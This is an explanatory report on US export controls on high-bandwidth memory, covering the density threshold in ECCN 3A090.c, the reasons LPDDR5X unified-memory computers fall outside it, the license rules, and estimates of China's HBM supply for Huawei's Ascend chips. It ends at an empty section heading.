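# High-bandwidth memory export controls and unified-memory computers built on LPDDR

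## Memory, AI models and export controls: the background

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked together and mounted beside a processor. Most chips in AI data centers use it. In December 2024, the United States began requiring export licenses for HBM bound for China, to slow China's production of AI chips. LPDDR5X, a type of memory developed from mobile phone memory, falls far below the control's technical threshold. Yet Apple's M-series computers and computers with AMD's Strix Halo processor use LPDDR5X to hold AI models too large for most graphics cards. Understanding why that matters for regulation requires some knowledge of how memory chips differ, how language models use them and how US export law works.

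### Kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the main working memory of nearly every computer. When someone runs an AI model, the computer copies it from permanent storage into DRAM, where the processor reads it. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it (hence "dynamic"), and the contents are lost when the power goes off.

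HBM, GDDR and LPDDR all store bits in this kind of cell. They differ in packaging, in the number of connections to the processor and in the speed of each connection. They are similar enough that manufacturers can move production from one to another. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in an online magazine on AI policy, attributes much of the estimated 50% rise in ordinary DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025 to a shift toward HBM.

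To build HBM, a manufacturer stacks up to sixteen thin pieces of silicon, called dies, and links them with through-silicon vias, vertical connections that run through the dies. A logic die at the bottom handles the traffic with the processor. The stack and processor sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with far finer wiring than a circuit board. The fine wiring allows 1,024 data connections per stack, or 2,048 in HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) report the resulting data rates per stack, which rose from 128 GB/s in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in HBM4. In July 2026 JEDEC, the industry's standards body, published a variant of HBM4 that needs no silicon interposer because it uses 512 faster connections instead of 2,048.

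GDDR is the memory used in graphics cards. Each chip has its own package, soldered to the circuit board around the processor. A board has room for far fewer connections than an interposer, so each connection has to run very fast. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for cheaper AI chips, uses sixteen GDDR7 packages with 512 connections in total to get 64 GB of capacity and about 2,000 GB/s of bandwidth, or 32 gigabits per second per connection. One HBM4 stack at the top of its specification offers the same capacity and bandwidth, with each connection running at a quarter of the speed. Nvidia's Rubin R100, a data-center chip, has eight HBM stacks.

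Engineers designed LPDDR (low-power double data rate) memory for phones, where battery life matters more than speed. It runs at low voltage over short wires and sits next to the processor or in the same package. LPDDR5X is a faster revision of LPDDR5. A computer maker can raise the total bandwidth by placing several LPDDR packages side by side, but each connection takes up some of the processor's limited edge length. For that reason, *SPAD* rejects LPDDR for its data-center chip.

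The table gives rough figures for these differences and includes ordinary DDR5, the memory modules used in desktop computers and servers, for comparison. The GDDR7 figures come from *SPAD* and the others from Ma and Patterson, except for the GDDR7 connection speed and the connection counts of the two modules, which are calculated from those figures by division.

| Memory | Data connections | Speed of each (gigabits/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Capacity (GB) | Power (watts) |
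|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 6.4 | 1,638 | 48 | 40 |
| Sixteen GDDR7 packages | 512 | 32 | 2,048 | 64 | – |
| One DDR5 module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 | 64 | 12 |
| One LPDDR5 module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 | 16 | 3 |

The connections in the HBM4 stack, the DDR5 module and the LPDDR5 module all run at the same speed. The HBM4 stack moves 32 times as much data per second as either module because it has 32 times as many connections. HBM4 also uses the most power per gigabyte, with about 1 GB per watt compared with about 5 GB per watt for DDR5 or LPDDR5.

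Capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes (GB), and bandwidth is how much data moves between memory and processor each second, in GB/s. The DDR5 module in the table has more capacity than the HBM4 stack (64 GB against 48 GB) but less bandwidth, so a processor needs about 1.25 seconds to read the whole module and about 0.03 seconds to read the whole stack. The prices of HBM and standard DDR memory have also diverged. According to Ma and Patterson, a gigabyte of HBM capacity cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while the cost of a gigabyte of DDR4, an older standard type, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the long-run divergence to return.

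### How language models use memory

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights: the numbers that training has fixed. Its size in memory follows from how many there are and how many bits each one takes:

size in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for running models in data centers, and 35 GB at 4 bits. This reduction, called quantization, stores each parameter less precisely and makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it is the main reason large models fit on personal computers.

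The formula gives 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit form, which is close to the size of a real one. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), a benchmark study, lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta with slightly fewer than 7 billion parameters, at 12.56 GiB, or about 13.5 GB. The machine also needs room for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. For Llama 2 7B, the cache grows by half a megabyte with every token (a word or part of a word) and reaches 2 GiB at the model's limit of 4,096 tokens.

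A model answers in two phases that load the hardware very differently. In prefill, the machine processes all the prompt's tokens together. It uses each weight it reads from memory for the whole prompt, so the limit is usually the speed of calculation. In decode, the machine produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights and the cache again for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the 140 GB case, in which reading the weights at 2,000 GB/s takes 70 milliseconds per token and the calculation takes half a millisecond. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, finds that for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill.

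Prefill, by contrast, makes little use of HBM's main advantage, its bandwidth. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured four Qwen3 models on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020, and found that about 97% of the HBM bandwidth went unused during prefill of a prompt of roughly 4,000 tokens. In a simulation reported in *SPAD*, cutting the bandwidth of Nvidia's newer H100 by 40% made prefill only 17% slower. HBM is therefore useful for running models mainly because of decode, which is becoming a larger share of the work because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and each token of that text requires a decode step.

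Data centers reduce the problem by batching requests, so that one pass over the weights can produce a token for each of many users. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory layout for graphics processors, notes that each added user also needs a separate cache, so memory capacity eventually limits the gain. Someone running a model alone on a desktop has little to batch, so each token takes nearly a full pass over the weights.

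How much data must be read per token depends on the model's design. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 experts. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, at 4 bits each. It fills 50 GB of memory, but single-user decode reads only about 5 GB per token, compared with all 50 GB for a dense model of the same size. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need a lot of memory capacity relative to the bandwidth they use, which makes them well suited to machines with plenty of slow memory.

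### Unified memory and graphics cards

A desktop computer with a separate graphics card has two separate sets of memory. The CPU, the general-purpose processor, uses modules on the main circuit board. The GPU, which does most of the arithmetic for an AI model, uses GDDR memory on its own card. If a model is too big for the card, part of it has to stay in the CPU's memory and reach the GPU over a connection called PCIe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives PCIe's bandwidth as 32 to 64 GB/s, compared with 2,000 GB/s or more for the HBM on a data-center GPU. A model therefore slows down sharply once it exceeds the card's capacity.

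In a unified-memory machine, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory. The GPU can use most of it directly, without copying data between pools, and performance doesn't drop sharply until a model outgrows the shared pool. The drawback is that both processors are limited by that pool's bandwidth.

Unified memory is an arrangement in which the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, while LPDDR is a type of memory. Apple and AMD combine them, but recent PlayStation and Xbox consoles have a unified pool of GDDR, and many thin laptops have both LPDDR and a separate graphics chip with its own memory. A rule covering one of these features would not automatically cover the other.

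### The vocabulary of US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover, among other things, dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An ECCN has five characters, according to BIS's *Classify your item*. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for finished items, equipment and components, and the 090 identifies the entry. A further letter marks a paragraph within the entry, so 3A090.c is the paragraph covering HBM shipped as a separate item. Goods that fall under the regulations but match no entry are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most customers without a license.

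An item on the list can still be exported, but the exporter must apply for a license for certain destinations or buyers. BIS decides the application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant can show why the case should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. The review policy can matter more than the listing itself. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-center chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, on conditions that included sufficient supply in the United States (BIS, 2026). Exporters still needed a license for the chip but had a better chance of getting one.

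BIS sorts destinations into lettered groups. Group D:5, listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is outside D:5, but the chip rules name it separately. The controls also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which cannot get around the HBM control by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

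These controls would achieve little if they bound only American manufacturers. According to AI Frontiers, three companies make 97% of the world's HBM, and only Micron is American, while SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. BIS applies the controls to the Korean firms through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to some goods that foreign companies make abroad.

BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) establishes US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods in two ways. The first covers goods made directly with specified technology or software that is already under US export rules. The second covers goods from a foreign factory whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the product of specified US technology or software. According to CSIS, Samsung and SK Hynix use American chipmaking tools for all their chips, so their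 HBM falls under the rule even when no American company takes part in the sale. BIS had applied the rule in 2020 to foreign firms that made chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Whether goods under the rule need a license still depends on the item, the destination and the buyer.

In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS explained why it added HBM to the controls. Almost all advanced chips for AI data centers contain HBM, and China's own AI chips relied on imported stacks. BIS also expected a threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimeter to separate HBM cleanly from the DRAM in consumer products.

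That is a sensible way to identify a component, but whole machines are harder to classify. The first product with HBM, released in 2015, was a graphics card for gamers, and BIS acknowledged that some HBM would end up in consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI. A desktop computer whose only memory is LPDDR5X, however, can run a large language model. These cases raise the question of whether a regulator can identify AI hardware by the kind of memory it contains.

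## What the December 2024 rule controls

ECCN 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. In a technical note to the entry, BIS defines the measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimeters

For a memory stack inside a package, exporters divide the bandwidth of the packaged device by the footprint of the package. For a bare stack, they use the footprint of the stack. Height is not counted, so stacking sixteen dies instead of eight does not increase the area. A product with a bandwidth density of exactly 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter falls outside the entry.

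BIS defines HBM broadly in this entry. Any DRAM chip counts as HBM if its memory bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standards. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the control by departing from the standard or renaming the product.

In the note, BIS excludes chips that combine HBM with a processor and mainly do processing, because other entries can cover them. The control still covers memory permanently attached to an interface chip. Every HBM stack has a logic die at its base, so without this clarification an exporter could have argued that the logic die made the stack a combined chip.

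BIS's note on memory does not specify which bandwidth figure exporters should use. For the AI chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, they must use the theoretical peak speed, taken from the highest figure the manufacturer claims. The choice of bandwidth figure makes no difference for most HBM, which is far above the threshold, but it matters for the older HBM2, which is close to it.

### Why BIS measures density

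BIS argues for controlling memory because fast processors can't work at full speed without memory to match, so it describes HBM as critical to both training and running AI models at scale. It fears these models could be used for military and intelligence work, cyberattacks, and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction.

BIS limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth alone because a chip designer could get around a bandwidth limit, at little extra cost, by using more and smaller stacks. If the limit had been 1,000 GB/s per stack, a stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, would exceed it at about 1,200 GB/s. A manufacturer could then sell stacks with half the area and half the bandwidth, and the designer could place twice as many around the processor. Total bandwidth would be the same, but no stack would exceed the limit. Each smaller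 stack would have the same density as the original, so a density limit would still cover them.

BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, and that the threshold would not cover ordinary consumer DRAM, which manufacturers don't optimize for very high bandwidth. It gave no bandwidth densities for particular products to support either claim, but readers can check both with simple arithmetic.

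### The threshold applied to four kinds of memory

The bandwidth of a stack or package is its number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by 8 to convert gigabits to gigabytes. An HBM2 stack has 1,024 connections at 2 gigabits per second each, which gives 256 GB/s. An HBM3E stack also has 1,024 connections, at up to about 9.6 gigabits per second each. A GDDR7 package has 32 connections at 32 gigabits per second, and a common kind of LPDDR5X package has 64 at about 8.5 gigabits per second.

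The areas in the table are approximate and assume typical commercial dimensions of 7.75 by 11.87 mm for HBM2, 11 by 11 mm for HBM3E, 12 by 14 mm for GDDR7 and 12.4 by 14 mm for LPDDR5X. Sizes vary between manufacturers, so the last column gives the area at which each product would be exactly at the control threshold.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area for a density of exactly 2 (mm²) |
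|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 | 121 | 10.2 | 614 |
| GDDR7 package | 128 | 168 | 0.76 | 64 |
| LPDDR5X package | 68 | 174 | 0.39 | 34 |

Both of BIS's claims hold for these products. The two kinds of HBM are above the threshold, and the two kinds of consumer memory are below it. No plausible error in the area figures would change that. The HBM3E stack would escape the control only if its footprint were five times as large, and the LPDDR5X package would be controlled only if it were smaller than a square 6 mm on a side.

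LPDDR5X reaches about a fifth of the threshold density. A package of the same size would need more than 347 GB/s to exceed the threshold, compared with the 68 GB/s it has. With 64 connections, each would have to run at more than 43 gigabits per second, which is faster than the GDDR7 in the table. At the existing speed, the package would need about 326 connections, five times the current number. The fastest LPDDR5X parts, at about 10.7 gigabits per second per connection, raise the density only to 0.49 GB/s per square millimeter, so ordinary improvements in speed will not bring this kind of package near the threshold.

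GDDR7 could come closer to the threshold of 2 GB/s per mm². The standard allows up to 48 gigabits per second per connection, which would give 192 GB/s per package and a density of 1.14. That is well below 2, but the calculation uses the area of the package, which is much larger than the silicon inside. If a manufacturer shipped the 128 GB/s chip as a bare die smaller than 64 mm², its density would exceed 2.

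Of the four, HBM2 is the closest to the limit. At 92 mm², it reaches a density of 2 GB/s per mm² when its bandwidth falls to 184 GB/s, or about 1.4 gigabits per second per connection. A manufacturer that sold HBM2 at a slightly lower speed could argue that the entry didn't cover it. BIS could answer that the silicon was capable of higher bandwidth, and the technical note doesn't settle which is right.

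The first generation of HBM had a higher bandwidth density than HBM2. Each stack provided only 128 GB/s, half as much as an HBM2 stack, but covered only about 40 mm², so its density was about 3.2 GB/s per mm².

Density also stays the same when a computer maker adds more memory. Eight of the LPDDR5X packages in the table together supply 546 GB/s, more than twice the bandwidth of an HBM2 stack, but they take up eight times the area of one package, so their density is still 0.39. A computer maker can therefore add a great deal of capacity and bandwidth with LPDDR5X without getting closer to the density limit. BIS chose that limit to stop designers from dividing HBM into smaller pieces, and it does not affect designers who combine many packages of slower memory.

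In data-center chips, however, space near the processor is scarce, so the density figure reflects a real advantage of HBM. At the densities in the table, 1,000 mm² of HBM3E beside the processor would provide about 10,200 GB/s of bandwidth, while the same area of LPDDR5X would provide about 390 GB/s.

### Who needs a license

BIS put the rule into effect on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply with the HBM provisions. Since then, companies have needed a license to send HBM to Macau or a country in Group D:5, or to transfer it to a new user or use within one of those places. The same requirement applies to the related software and technology, so a company also needs a license to send its HBM production know-how to China.

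For shipments anywhere else, BIS requires a license if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the HBM is for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. This headquarters rule covers Huawei's foreign subsidiaries.

The license requirement for HBM covers fewer destinations than the one BIS set for AI chips in the same entry. The chip requirement also covered countries in groups D:1 and D:4. HBM can go to a country in those groups without a license if the country isn't also in D:5 and no restriction applies to the buyer or the intended use.

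How BIS reviews an application depends mainly on who will receive the HBM. If the recipient is in China but has its headquarters and ultimate parent outside Macau and the D:5 countries, BIS presumes it will approve the license. An American company's packaging plant in China is one example. For all other applications under the destination requirement, including those to supply a Chinese company in China, BIS presumes it will refuse.

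BIS also excluded separately shipped HBM from Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, two license exceptions that it offers for some AI chips. A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license if the shipment meets set conditions. BIS worried that buyers would divert separately shipped HBM into more powerful chips. It created a separate exception for this memory, with conditions designed to prevent diversion.

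### License Exception HBM

License Exception HBM applies only to memory with a density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. By the calculation above, standard HBM2 qualifies at 2.8 and HBM3E does not. HBM2E, the generation between HBM2 and HBM3, is also too dense at about 4.2 (about 460 GB/s over 110 mm²). The fastest HBM2, at 2.4 gigabits per second per connection, is almost exactly at the limit, so its eligibility depends on the precise dimensions of the stack.

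The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or in a country in Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea. Its ultimate parent can't be based in Macau or a D:5 country. The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the plant that will package it with the processor. BIS rules out sales to distributors. It also bars shipments through intermediaries, unless the packaging plant has hired them for freight forwarding or customs clearance.

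Suppose a company designs a networking chip that uses HBM2 but falls below the performance thresholds for controlled AI chips. It buys the memory from a South Korean manufacturer, which ships the stacks to a packaging plant in China. What happens next depends on who owns the plant:

- If the plant belongs to a company based in the United States or certain partner countries, the plant must confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the finished chips to the designer.
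- If the plant belongs to anyone else, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter. The exporter counts the HBM stacks inside them and compares the number with its original shipment before passing the chips on to the designer.

On the second route, the exporter must explain any difference of more than 1% before it delivers the chips or sends more HBM. For a shipment of 10,000 stacks, that means a difference of more than 100. If the exporter can't explain the difference, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

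On both routes, the finished chip must stay below the thresholds for controlled AI chips, though the first route has a narrow allowance for work under a temporary general license. The exception also does not cover packaging at any facility that produces advanced chips in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS said the exception was meant to let American and allied companies continue work that raised no security concern. The conditions allow somewhat more than that. The second route permits packaging at Chinese-owned plants, and the chip's designer doesn't have to be American or allied, as long as no other rule bars the designer from receiving the memory. The main safeguards are the limits on the finished chip and the count of the stacks.

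### The temporary general license

A general license authorizes a class of shipments in advance, so companies don't have to apply for each one. In December 2024, BIS added HBM to its existing temporary general license for AI chips that pass through China during manufacturing. The license covers work such as assembly, inspection, testing and distribution at sites in China that belong to companies based elsewhere.

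The finished goods generally have to go to users outside the countries that the AI-chip controls cover. BIS made a further allowance for HBM, with consumer electronics in mind. Once a manufacturer has built the memory into a product that isn't itself on the list of controlled computing items, the product can go to users anywhere, including China, unless another export rule applies.

Because of a drafting problem, the order's general license, read literally, doesn't lift the destination requirement for HBM. It lifts the license requirements in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), but BIS placed the HBM requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(i) and expressly excluded HBM from (a)(6)(iii). BIS's explanation makes clear, however, that it meant the license to cover HBM.

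The HBM part of the general license ends on December 31, 2026. BIS said it wanted to give companies time to adjust. After that date, a foreign-owned plant in China can still receive HBM if the supplier gets an individual license, which BIS presumes it will approve, or meets the conditions of License Exception HBM. The end of the general license would mean more paperwork and possible delays for those plants.

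### What has changed since

BIS has amended the surrounding rules several times without announcing a change to the 2 GB/s threshold or the end date. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the rules for companies that make and package AI chips. It revised a different part of the order that contains the general license and did not change the HBM date. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, last updated in February 2025, keeps the limit of 3.3.

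BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the most recent change, took effect on November 19, 2026. It concerns data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies, shipments of AI chips to five more countries, and the checks on chip manufacturers. It doesn't amend part 736 of the regulations, which contains the general license, so as of early December 2026 the license was still due to end on December 31. The rule amends the parts that contain 3A090.c and License Exception HBM, but BIS's summary mentions no change to either.

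In January 2025, BIS changed a separate definition of advanced DRAM. It uses this definition to restrict the supply of equipment and American expertise to factories in China and other D:5 countries, not to restrict memory shipments. Under the December 2024 version, a DRAM chip counted as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. BIS had taken those figures from an industry roadmap, then found that they didn't match the chips factories actually made. The January rule widened the limits to 0.0026 square micrometers and 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. It also added a test for dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias and corrected a note that had measured capacity in gigabytes instead of gigabits.

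LPDDR5X and HBM are both far above the second definition's threshold of 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. A 16 GB LPDDR5X package with the dimensions above holds about 0.74 gigabits per square millimeter, and an 8 GB HBM2 stack holds about 0.70. Although their storage densities are similar, HBM2 moves about seven times as much data per second through each unit of area. US rules therefore restrict the tools a Chinese factory would need to make memory like this LPDDR5X package, but the HBM control in 3A090.c does not cover the finished package.

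### Memory sold under other names

The definition in 3A090.c can cover DRAM that nobody sells as HBM. Suppose a manufacturer designs its own stack with 512 connections, half as many as HBM2, and runs each at 4 gigabits per second. The stack supplies 256 GB/s. If it covers 100 mm², its bandwidth density is 2.56 GB/s per mm², and an exporter needs the same licenses as for standard HBM.

A low-power memory stack for phones could exceed the threshold in the same way. A stack with a bandwidth of 200 GB/s and a package area of 80 mm² would have a density of 2.5 GB/s per mm². BIS would control it even if the manufacturer called it LPDDR and sold it only for consumer devices. The threshold separates HBM from consumer memory because of how manufacturers build their products today, and BIS would have to reconsider it if wide, compact memory became common in phones.

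Stacking alone doesn't bring memory under the control. Some server memory uses DDR5 dies stacked and linked with through-silicon vias, much as in HBM. The stacking is meant to add capacity, and the package may still have only eight data connections. At 6.4 gigabits per second each, they supply 6.4 GB/s. Over an area of about 110 mm², that is a bandwidth density of 0.06 GB/s per mm², lower than that of the LPDDR5X package.

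Packaging can also change whether a product is controlled, because exporters must use the area of the package when there is one. An HBM2 stack in a package of 132 mm², or about 11.5 mm on a side, would have a density of 1.94 and fall outside the entry. The larger package would take up scarce space beside the processor and would still need to carry all 1,024 connections. Avoiding the control this way with HBM3E would require a package about 25 mm on a side, which is far less practical. The weakness is therefore mostly limited to the oldest and slowest HBM.

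The control has one limit based on the type of memory. BIS's broader definition of HBM covers DRAM, but manufacturers have proposed similar stacks made of flash, the memory that stores files in phones and solid-state drives. A flash stack could exceed 2 GB/s per square millimeter, but the technical note does not clearly include it in the entry.

The rule controls DRAM according to a package's bandwidth relative to its area, and BIS uses "HBM" to mean separately shipped DRAM that exceeds the limit. LPDDR5X is outside this control because its packages have too little bandwidth for their area. The DRAM's product name, standard and number of stacked dies don't affect the result, nor do the amount of memory in the computer and the size of the AI model it can hold.

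## Whether the control has limited Chinese AI chips

BIS expected the control to slow China's production of AI chips because those chips relied on imported HBM. For that to work, the control had to stop most imports, and Chinese companies had to lack a good replacement. Memory also had to be scarcer than the other parts of a chip, because extra HBM doesn't help a company that has run out of processors.

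Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend series. Nearly all the production figures are outside estimates.

### Imports and the stockpile

Chinese AI chips depend on imported HBM. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

Chinese companies prepared for the control by buying high-bandwidth memory in bulk. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the control's announcement and its compliance deadline. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13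 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

The stockpile let output keep rising after the control took effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. They calculated that it would have made 1,175,000 in 2025 with enough HBM for every available processor. Epoch AI's figures cast some doubt on that shortfall, because they suggest that Huawei entered 2026 with enough imported HBM for another 430,000 910Cs. If so, Huawei was either rationing its memory in 2025 or short of something else.

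### How many chips the memory allows

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, which makes 2026 a better test of the control than 2025. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in the year, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably closer to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Imported HBM | 430,000 |
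| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Imported HBM | 80,000 |

Total output nearly doubles from 2025, but the number of chips with HBM falls slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000. Fewer than a third of the 750,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI also calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing speed, while Nvidia's production for the year equals about 23 million.

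Estimates of how many AI chips Chinese HBM alone could support in 2026 vary by a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. A February 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers estimated about 600,000 chips, assuming 7 million stacks, eight stacks per chip, and a 30% loss of chips during packaging. The commentary calls the 7 million "dies", but the calculation works only if they are complete stacks. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips covers only Huawei. In its model, Huawei gets three quarters of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer. The same model implies about 310,000 chips for China as a whole.

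These numbers depend heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's planned HBM capacity only in December, and that a silicon wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, the estimate would be nearly a million Huawei chips made with Chinese HBM.

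### How much HBM CXMT makes

CXMT makes ordinary memory at scale, and it took 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). HBM is harder to make, and reports disagree about how much progress CXMT has made on it.

On August 31, 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Both reports could be right if the August output consisted of samples. On November 25, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company yet had HBM in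 volume.

This may not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips, because "volume" has no fixed meaning. Each of those chips has four stacks, so the estimate implies a little under a million working stacks in 2026. By the same estimates, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM. The reports also cover different generations of memory. Epoch AI's estimate requires HBM3 or better, whereas The Information and Reuters were reporting on HBM3E. As recently as February, AI Frontiers described CXMT as making HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016.

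The sources agree more closely on yield, the share of products that work. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report from June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated a yield of about 25% for HBM3 stacks with eight memory dies. They assumed that 35% of the dies would pass testing and 70% of the assembled stacks would work, and multiplied the two. They expected a lower yield for twelve-die stacks.

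The agreement between the two figures is encouraging but weak evidence, since one comes from two anonymous insiders and the other from a model of an older product. The 70% in AI Frontiers' calculation is a different measure because it refers to finished AI chips. CXMT's HBM3E may also perform worse than its name implies, since one of Reuters' sources said that in testing it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

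### Substitutes for standard HBM

In September 2025, Huawei announced two types of memory of its own design. HiZQ 2.0 is for training models and for decode, and provides 144 GB of capacity and 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper. HiBL 1.0 is a cheaper type for prefill and recommendation systems.

Huawei calls both types HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that the memory in the prefill chip, the 950PR, is HBM. The memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip are too far from the processor for HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth is also only 1,600 GB/s, half that of the older 910C, which has the same 128 GB of capacity. Still, ordinary LPDDR5X packages would not easily reach even 1,600 GB/s. Eight 16 GB packages would provide the capacity but only about a third of the bandwidth. Huawei would need many more packages of lower capacity,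 or a custom design with more connections. Epoch AI considers a custom design from CXMT possible.

Huawei found a use for memory slower than HBM by building a separate chip for prefill, which needs much less bandwidth than decode. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR and GDDR as too slow for leading models and large-scale use, which may be true of decode. If Epoch AI is right, half the Ascends made in 2026 contain no HBM and Huawei is saving its HBM for the chips that need it most, so the shortage has affected the design of Huawei's chips more than their number.

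Huawei's brand also doesn't show who made the memory, so Huawei-branded HBM is weak evidence that China can make HBM for itself. Downing notes that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source. Epoch AI assumes that the HBM in the 950DT comes from CXMT, XMC and foreign manufacturers.

Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, which it will present at a chip conference in February 2027. The stack has five layers and 4,096 data connections, twice as many connections as HBM4. Even at 2.4 gigabits per second per connection, the speed of the fastest HBM2, it could match the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the connection density of the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. The design is still a research result, and how it relates to the memory in Ascend chips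 is unclear.

*China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) describes CXMT's shift toward custom DRAM for chips with vertically stacked layers, which is another possible way around its difficulties with HBM. Placing memory directly above or below the processor lets connections run across the whole face of the chip instead of only along its edges. Chinese companies have made samples and have projects under way with customers. Samsung and SK Hynix are moving cautiously because standard memory is so profitable, which gives CXMT an opening. But nobody has shown that the custom memory can match HBM for running AI models, and its cost and yield in mass production are unknown.

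### Gaps in the controls

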